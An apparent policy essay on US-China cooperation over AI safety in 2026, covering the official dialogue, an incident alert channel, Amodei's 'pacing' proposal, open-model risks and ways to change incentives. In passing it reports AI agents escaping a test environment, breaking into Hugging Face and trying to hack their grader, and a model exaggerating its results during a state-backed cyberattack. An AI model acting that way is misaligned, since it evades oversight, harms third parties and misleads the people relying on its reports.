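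Such meetings are good for spreading concepts and introducing people who may later advise their governments. They are less suited to sharing secrets, which the participants have no authority to reveal, or to securing commitments, because a scientist can't promise that a ministry will act. China created CnAISDA partly to have a body that could take part in these conversations.

Some people want to bypass the slower national governments. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested in 2026 that his state could try cooperating with China first and build trust that others could extend. California regulates the largest American developers, so it has experience to share, but it doesn't control export rules or intelligence agencies.

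### When a safety method makes a rival stronger

Sharing a safety method can also make a rival's AI more capable. Training from human feedback is the best-known case. It makes a model follow people's intentions more closely, and it also helped turn programs that only continued a text into assistants people would pay for.

Tests for dangerous abilities can have the same effect. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, testers write questions about the hardest steps and mark the model's answers against a key. A weapons programme that obtained the questions and the key would learn which steps matter and could use the material to train a model. A test of whether a model can evade its monitors might also help someone train a model to evade them.

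Sheehan accepts that testing a model for an ability is sometimes hard to distinguish from building that ability, and he wants exchanges to lean heavily towards safety. He writes that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a method that would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

His two percentages measure different things, so a government has to estimate what each is worth before comparing them. Suppose a Chinese model has a 4% chance of causing an accident that would do 400 units of harm in the United States. A method that makes the model 25% safer cuts the chance to 3% and spares Americans 4 units of expected harm. The United States should share the method if it expects a 2% more capable rival to do it less harm than that. An official who thinks that whoever leads in AI will win everything may estimate that harm at 10 units and refuse. Officials who agree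 about how well the method works can therefore still disagree about whether to share it.

The rival may also respond to safer AI by developing it faster. In Gan's model of three racing companies, faster development cancelled about a quarter of the benefit of better safety research. A safety method also helps outsiders only if it reduces the risks to them. For example, a method that makes a Chinese attack drone 25% less likely to hit Chinese troops doesn't protect anyone else.

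Some areas of safety research are less risky for rivals to share than others. Ben Bucknall and colleagues compared them in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), asking whether joint work in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They judged verification and shared protocols the most suitable. Verification means checking what a developer is doing, such as whether it is using its computers as it promised. A protocol is an agreed procedure, for instance for responding to an accident. Neither requires a country to explain how it builds its best models. Joint tests of those models would be riskier, because the results would show what the models can do.

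This fits Ding's finding that a simple idea for a nuclear lock passed between enemies more easily than a modern design. Sheehan similarly suggests that if technical exchanges on AI look too dangerous, the two sides can discuss their general approach to testing but not the tests themselves.

RAND's 2025 commentary on AI security also looks for ways to engage China without spreading technology. Incident reporting, which China's AI rules already require in some form, suits this purpose well because an official can describe who must report an accident, and how quickly, without revealing anything about a model. The two governments chose incident reporting for their first concrete agreement in 2026.

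### The official talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The two governments had more success supporting general texts that they did not draft together. Both had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, and China co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution on AI in 2024.

Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, and the two governments then agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. In July, former American officials argued that the dialogue would serve American security by giving Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good argument for a sceptical American audience, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to share less in the talks.

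The first session took place in September, when economic officials met in New York to prepare for Xi's visit. The two sides discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the AI discussion, which China's Commerce Ministry called the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The talks also covered tariffs and investment, and the ministry said follow-up work would stay within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

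This arrangement gives the dialogue senior leaders who meet often. It also makes it easier to trade safety for something else, which Sheehan warned against. Officials negotiating tariffs the same week may be tempted to offer a safety measure, and a government that adopts one as a concession may drop it when the trade deal ends.

After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

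| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement still used "AI". The governments agreed on more important matters, but neither announcement defines an incident or requires either country to test a model. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he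 wanted to preserve the American lead.

玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, published an article titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). The article cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November. It proposes that the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. It also calls for more countries to have a voice in AI governance.

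### Did the November dialogue take place?

On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious the same day, saying that officials had talked "at a technical level" and heard each other's perspective, but that there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

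Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible because two governments can cooperate without accepting global rules.

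The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne reported his comments in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but his account is one official's summary in a television interview. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each target or only that someone orders the operation. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

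It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described it as planned for that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a meeting, a postponement or a result. They may have met quietly, or the White House might count the technical talks that Rubio mentioned, since it had promised an exchange "by" November. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry publicised the first meeting of the two countries' new Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November. If the AI dialogue had produced something comparable, one of the governments would probably have said so. The next opportunity is the leaders' meeting in Miami in mid-December.

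The official talks had therefore produced an agreement to keep talking, an agreement in principle on an incident channel and, according to Bessent, an understanding on military AI. None of these yet requires developers in either country to change anything.

### What an alert can do without trust

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory's test environment and breaks into an American company's servers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. American officials would probably suspect a Chinese cyberattack. If Beijing told them within an hour which agent it was and which computers it was using, they could shut it out sooner and might decide not to retaliate.

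They could use most of this message without trusting the sender, because their own engineers could check whether the intrusion came from the computers Beijing named and behaved as described. They couldn't easily check whether the escape was an accident, and a government might use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. Bessent says one purpose of the dialogue is to prevent misunderstandings, but an alert can do that only if the two governments can tell a real accident from an attack reported as one.

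A government also has reasons not to send an alert, since it would have to admit that it lost control of a system and might reveal how capable that system is. It is therefore most likely to use the channel when the rival will discover the accident anyway, as foreigners did after Chernobyl, and might blame the government for something worse. It is least likely to report a dangerous failure that stays inside a laboratory, although the rival could learn the most from that kind.

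Officials can also report only what companies tell them. American federal law doesn't require AI developers to report dangerous failures, and China's generative AI rules exempt models used only for internal research. Each government could close the gap in its own rules without waiting for the other, and would then learn about accidents at home sooner, even if it never alerted its rival.

An alert channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off its coast in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line, and China refused the call. The public statements about the AI channel didn't say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

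Abiri argues that an incident channel has a more basic limit, because it starts to work only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent said he expected a similar exchange on testing.

Such a discussion can be useful even if neither side believes the other's promises. Sheehan thinks it can build confidence in the other side's understanding of the technology, though not in its intentions. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can ask which test they use, when in training they run it and what result would stop a release. Officials who have prepared for the danger will have detailed answers. Detailed answers don't guarantee that they would stop a release, but vague answers would suggest that nobody has worked out how to stop one.

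## Where does self-interest fall short?

No one in the official talks has asked either country to develop AI more slowly. Slowing down would weaken a country's position in the race more than almost any other safety measure, because a country that did it alone would give up part of any lead it had. The head of a leading American laboratory nevertheless proposed a slowdown in September 2026. The reactions in Washington and Beijing are the hardest test so far of what the two governments will give up for safety.

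### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

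By "pacing", Amodei means that companies would take long enough to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. This doesn't require halting all training. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan starts with each company giving independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. The democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the evaluator access at once, but the limits on speed, which could burden it much more, depended on other companies and governments.

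The essay also asked for tighter controls on China, because Amodei thinks America can slow down only as far as its lead allows. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that he wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from "distilling" American models, or training a model on another model's answers. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as expecting such measures to widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

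This plan is consistent for the United States, since a country with a bigger lead loses less by being careful. But the same controls discourage caution in China, because a country that is behind and can't buy the best chips has even less reason to slow down.

### Two refusals

On 14 September a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering", and Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". The same day, President Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

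Trump thought the proposed slowdown in American development would help China by giving Chinese companies time to catch up. Beijing thought the proposal was a plan to hold China back, because it also included tighter chip controls, which would take that time away.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. One possible answer is that, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a company loses far less under a rule that binds everyone than by holding back alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who supported pacing, said that competitive pressure should not justify recklessness but that companies would need the government's help with international coordination. A less flattering answer is that the leading company benefits from a rule that stops others from catching up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial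 competition causes a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself.

Before Xi's September visit, Trump wrote that he would discuss AI with him but wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too (SCSP, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The two governments agreed to talk and to set up the incident channel, but neither agreed to slow anything down. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies announced a voluntary accord. Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

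By 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). On 20 November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Such reversals give Beijing little reason to plan around any of his statements.

### What Chinese sceptics doubt

Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, disagree with Americans who took Beijing's reply as a rejection of any cooperation on safety. They examined the official statements and state-media editorials, followed the discussion in Chinese technology and business media, and talked to people in China's AI policy community. They found that much of the technical and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but had not rejected it. Even the editorials said little about pacing and concentrated on how Amodei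 and others describe China. Sheehan and Zhuang argue that if a proposal comes with an attack on the Communist Party, the Party will respond to the attack rather than the proposal.

Many of the sceptics distrust Amodei's motives. According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by admitting he needed China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back. An analysis from Fudan University examined the commercial and political interests behind an earlier Amodei essay on AI policy.

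Other sceptics doubt that a slowdown is feasible. "No company will actually slow down," the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. He thinks each company wants the others to slow down while it keeps running.

A state newspaper chose several of these critics, so their remarks show what the objections are but not how many people share them. In private conversations, some influential members of the policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response, but people who talk to an American think tank may be unusually open to its ideas.

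Independent evaluators might convince sceptics who think companies would cheat. Sceptics who suspect containment would probably want the United States to drop its chip controls, but Amodei sees those controls as part of what makes a slowdown feasible. Dropping them would weaken support for the plan in Washington.

### When open models do harm abroad

Safeguards on openly released models may mostly protect foreigners, whereas a slowdown at least protects the country that slows down. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 (*Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models*, 2026). If criminals use such a model to attack hospitals in Brazil, China's government bears hardly any of the loss.

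In the earlier worked example, a safety measure prevented 20 units of expected harm, 12 of them at home, at a direct cost of 5. Suppose an open model could do the same total harm, but only 15% of it would fall at home. The government would then count a benefit of only 3 against the cost of 5 and reject the measure, even though it would prevent 20 units of harm worldwide. Because this calculation doesn't involve a race, a treaty that only made both rivals slow down would not change the result.

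A government's hackers have used another country's open model in at least one documented case. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that malware sent to Ukrainian officials used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write its commands. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The commands only collected files and system information, and a competent hacker could have written them without the model. The case is therefore better evidence that attackers can easily get open models than that the models help them much.

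Open American models spread across borders just as easily. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had used Meta's Llama to build a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them once it published the weights. Developers also get no automatic record of what people do with a downloaded model. Investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, so the known cases are a poor guide to the total number.

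China has commercial reasons to keep its models open. It competes aggressively on "cost, openness and distribution", according to a JPMorgan analysis quoted in Global Times. Some Chinese developers also think openness is fairer. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in September that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone and that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He thought closing the best models would leave a few companies in control of most resources.

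Limits on open release in China are still modest. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and China's leaders are moving towards keeping the most capable models closed. Self-interest can explain this shift, because a model that is good at breaking into networks can break into Chinese ones too. But self-interest gives Beijing a strong reason to stop open release only once a model seriously threatens China, which may be well after it threatens countries with weaker defences.

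### When the harm is deliberate

A government ignores the harm that its developers' open models cause abroad. A government that builds AI for espionage or attack counts some harm abroad as a benefit, so making that AI more reliable increases the danger to others.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The model did most of the work, but it sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Training an AI agent to report its work truthfully is a safety measure, but it would also make the agent more useful for espionage like this.

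The United States has similar ambitions. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations using AI. The council presumes that the targets were in China and Iran. The same month, the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Both actions make sense for a government that wants to have a dangerous ability and deny it to others.

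Self-interest gives bystanders some protection, but it doesn't protect a weapon's intended targets. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. It also reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. An attacker who wants to avoid that embarrassment will prefer a weapon that hits only its target. But a more precise NotPetya would not have helped Ukraine, and safer laboratories at Sverdlovsk would not have protected the people the Soviet Union meant its germ weapons for.

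Governments can restrain each other from deliberate attacks by threatening retaliation, hardening their networks or agreeing on forbidden targets. These methods predate AI and depend on what the other side does. Unilateral safety measures cannot achieve the same restraint.

### Would a clear danger bring the rivals together?

The best argument for relying on self-interest is that a true loss of control, unlike misuse or an attack, would hurt the country that caused it. As the danger becomes clearer, each government should want to prevent it even if it cares nothing for its rival. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Singer predicts that Beijing's position may well change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Chen (2026) makes a similar argument against the race in Chinese state media, writing in *US AI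 race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that a "winner" cannot escape AI's risks.

On 16 November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. However, some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, and it didn't call for slowing down.

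Self-interest leads governments to adopt safety measures only if their leaders believe the danger applies to their own systems. The Hugging Face attack helped convince Amodei that the industry had to slow down, but Trump called the danger a hoax two months after the attack. Small accidents are easy to dismiss because nobody is hurt and engineers can fix the particular fault. The same post reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", though Amodei considers it one of the two main reasons to slow down.

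Leaders also need enough time to act between the first convincing warning and the disaster. In the dispute over nuclear locks, about eighteen months passed between the tour that alarmed Holifield's committee and Kennedy's order, and officials expected the installation to take another two years, even though the device was cheap and most officials thought it would work. Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months for a much more dangerous swarm may be wrong, but if it is roughly right, governments don't have that long. Soviet engineers could repair their remaining reactors after Chernobyl, but after a permanent loss of control, nobody could use the lessons to repair anything.

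Even governments that believe the warning in time have to decide who slows down first. Thompson often hears Americans reason that they must slow down, that they can't unless China does, and that China won't. Ma, on the other side, takes nearly the same view of American companies. Individual engineers feel this pressure too. Liu wrote that if he stopped work or sabotaged his own company's training, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". The weakest step in the American argument is the claim that China won't slow down. Sheehan and Zhuang found people there who are interested in doing so under the right conditions, though that doesn't mean the government has agreed to it.

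### Preferring the gamble

A government might believe all of this and still race, because it fears defeat more than the added risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks defeat would be half as bad as a catastrophe. He is sure his country will be defeated if it holds back, and he sees an even chance of defeat if it races and no catastrophe happens. Ignoring any other benefit of winning, he should race unless he thinks racing adds more than about a 33% chance of catastrophe. If he thinks defeat would be as bad as a catastrophe, he should race unless he thinks racing makes catastrophe certain.

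People who worry a great deal about AI can still refuse to lose the race to build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also believes careful companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In a paper about two possible outcomes in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. Chinese leaders who expect the United States to use a lasting lead against them have the same reason to keep racing.

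The example may make the gamble look better than it is. It assumes that the official's country would avoid the catastrophe by holding back, which would favour restraint if true. But it also assumes that losing the race would be a disaster, and Sheehan, for one, doubts that superintelligence would give either country such a decisive advantage. If the loser only became poorer and less influential, defeat might be a twentieth as bad as a catastrophe, and an added risk of about 2.6% would be too much to accept. The two governments could therefore become more cautious without learning anything new about AI, if each became less afraid of what the other would do after winning.

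### Changing the incentives

Verification could make restraint less risky by showing each side whether the other was complying. The most developed proposal for companies is Amodei's evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But neither government is likely to let the other's experts into its best laboratories, because they could learn how to build the models. Remote methods would have to show that a data centre was obeying a limit without revealing much else. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers. Singer says that the science of verification is "nascent" and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. That is a good reason to fund the research now, without assuming it will be ready in a year. Each country also benefits from such methods at home, because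 regulators need to check their own companies.

Reciprocal steps need less trust at the start. One government takes a limited measure, announces it, and takes another only if the rival responds. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in short-range nuclear weapons and invited Moscow to match them. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty. Bush had a selfish reason to move fast, since the Soviet Union was falling apart and he worried about who would control its weapons. But there was no system for inspecting the cuts, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed them. The Soviet Union was also too weak to keep competing, unlike China's AI industry. For AI, each government might first close the gaps in its own incident-reporting rules. Because this would have little effect on either side's position in the race, it would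 also be weak evidence of whether either would accept a slower pace.

With a conditional commitment, a government could pass a law that takes effect only if its rival adopts an equivalent one, so neither would have to slow down alone. The law could use the terms of Amodei's proposed legislation, which include outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. However, each government would need to verify that the other had met the condition. Companies may also have trouble making such promises to each other. Leicht points out that the government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination, and that one major developer outside the agreement could leave almost as much risk as having no agreement.

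A condition can also be a threat. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to "throttle" China to get a mutual one. Such a threat gives Beijing a reason to negotiate even if it doubts that AI is dangerous. But it works only if the United States would hold back once China agreed, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports new American curbs on AI chips around the time of the November summit. If Chinese leaders expect the curbs whatever they do, they have no reason to make concessions to avoid them. Pressure may also produce the half-hearted compliance that Sheehan warned about, which is a serious problem when safety work requires people to look for faults they would rather not find.
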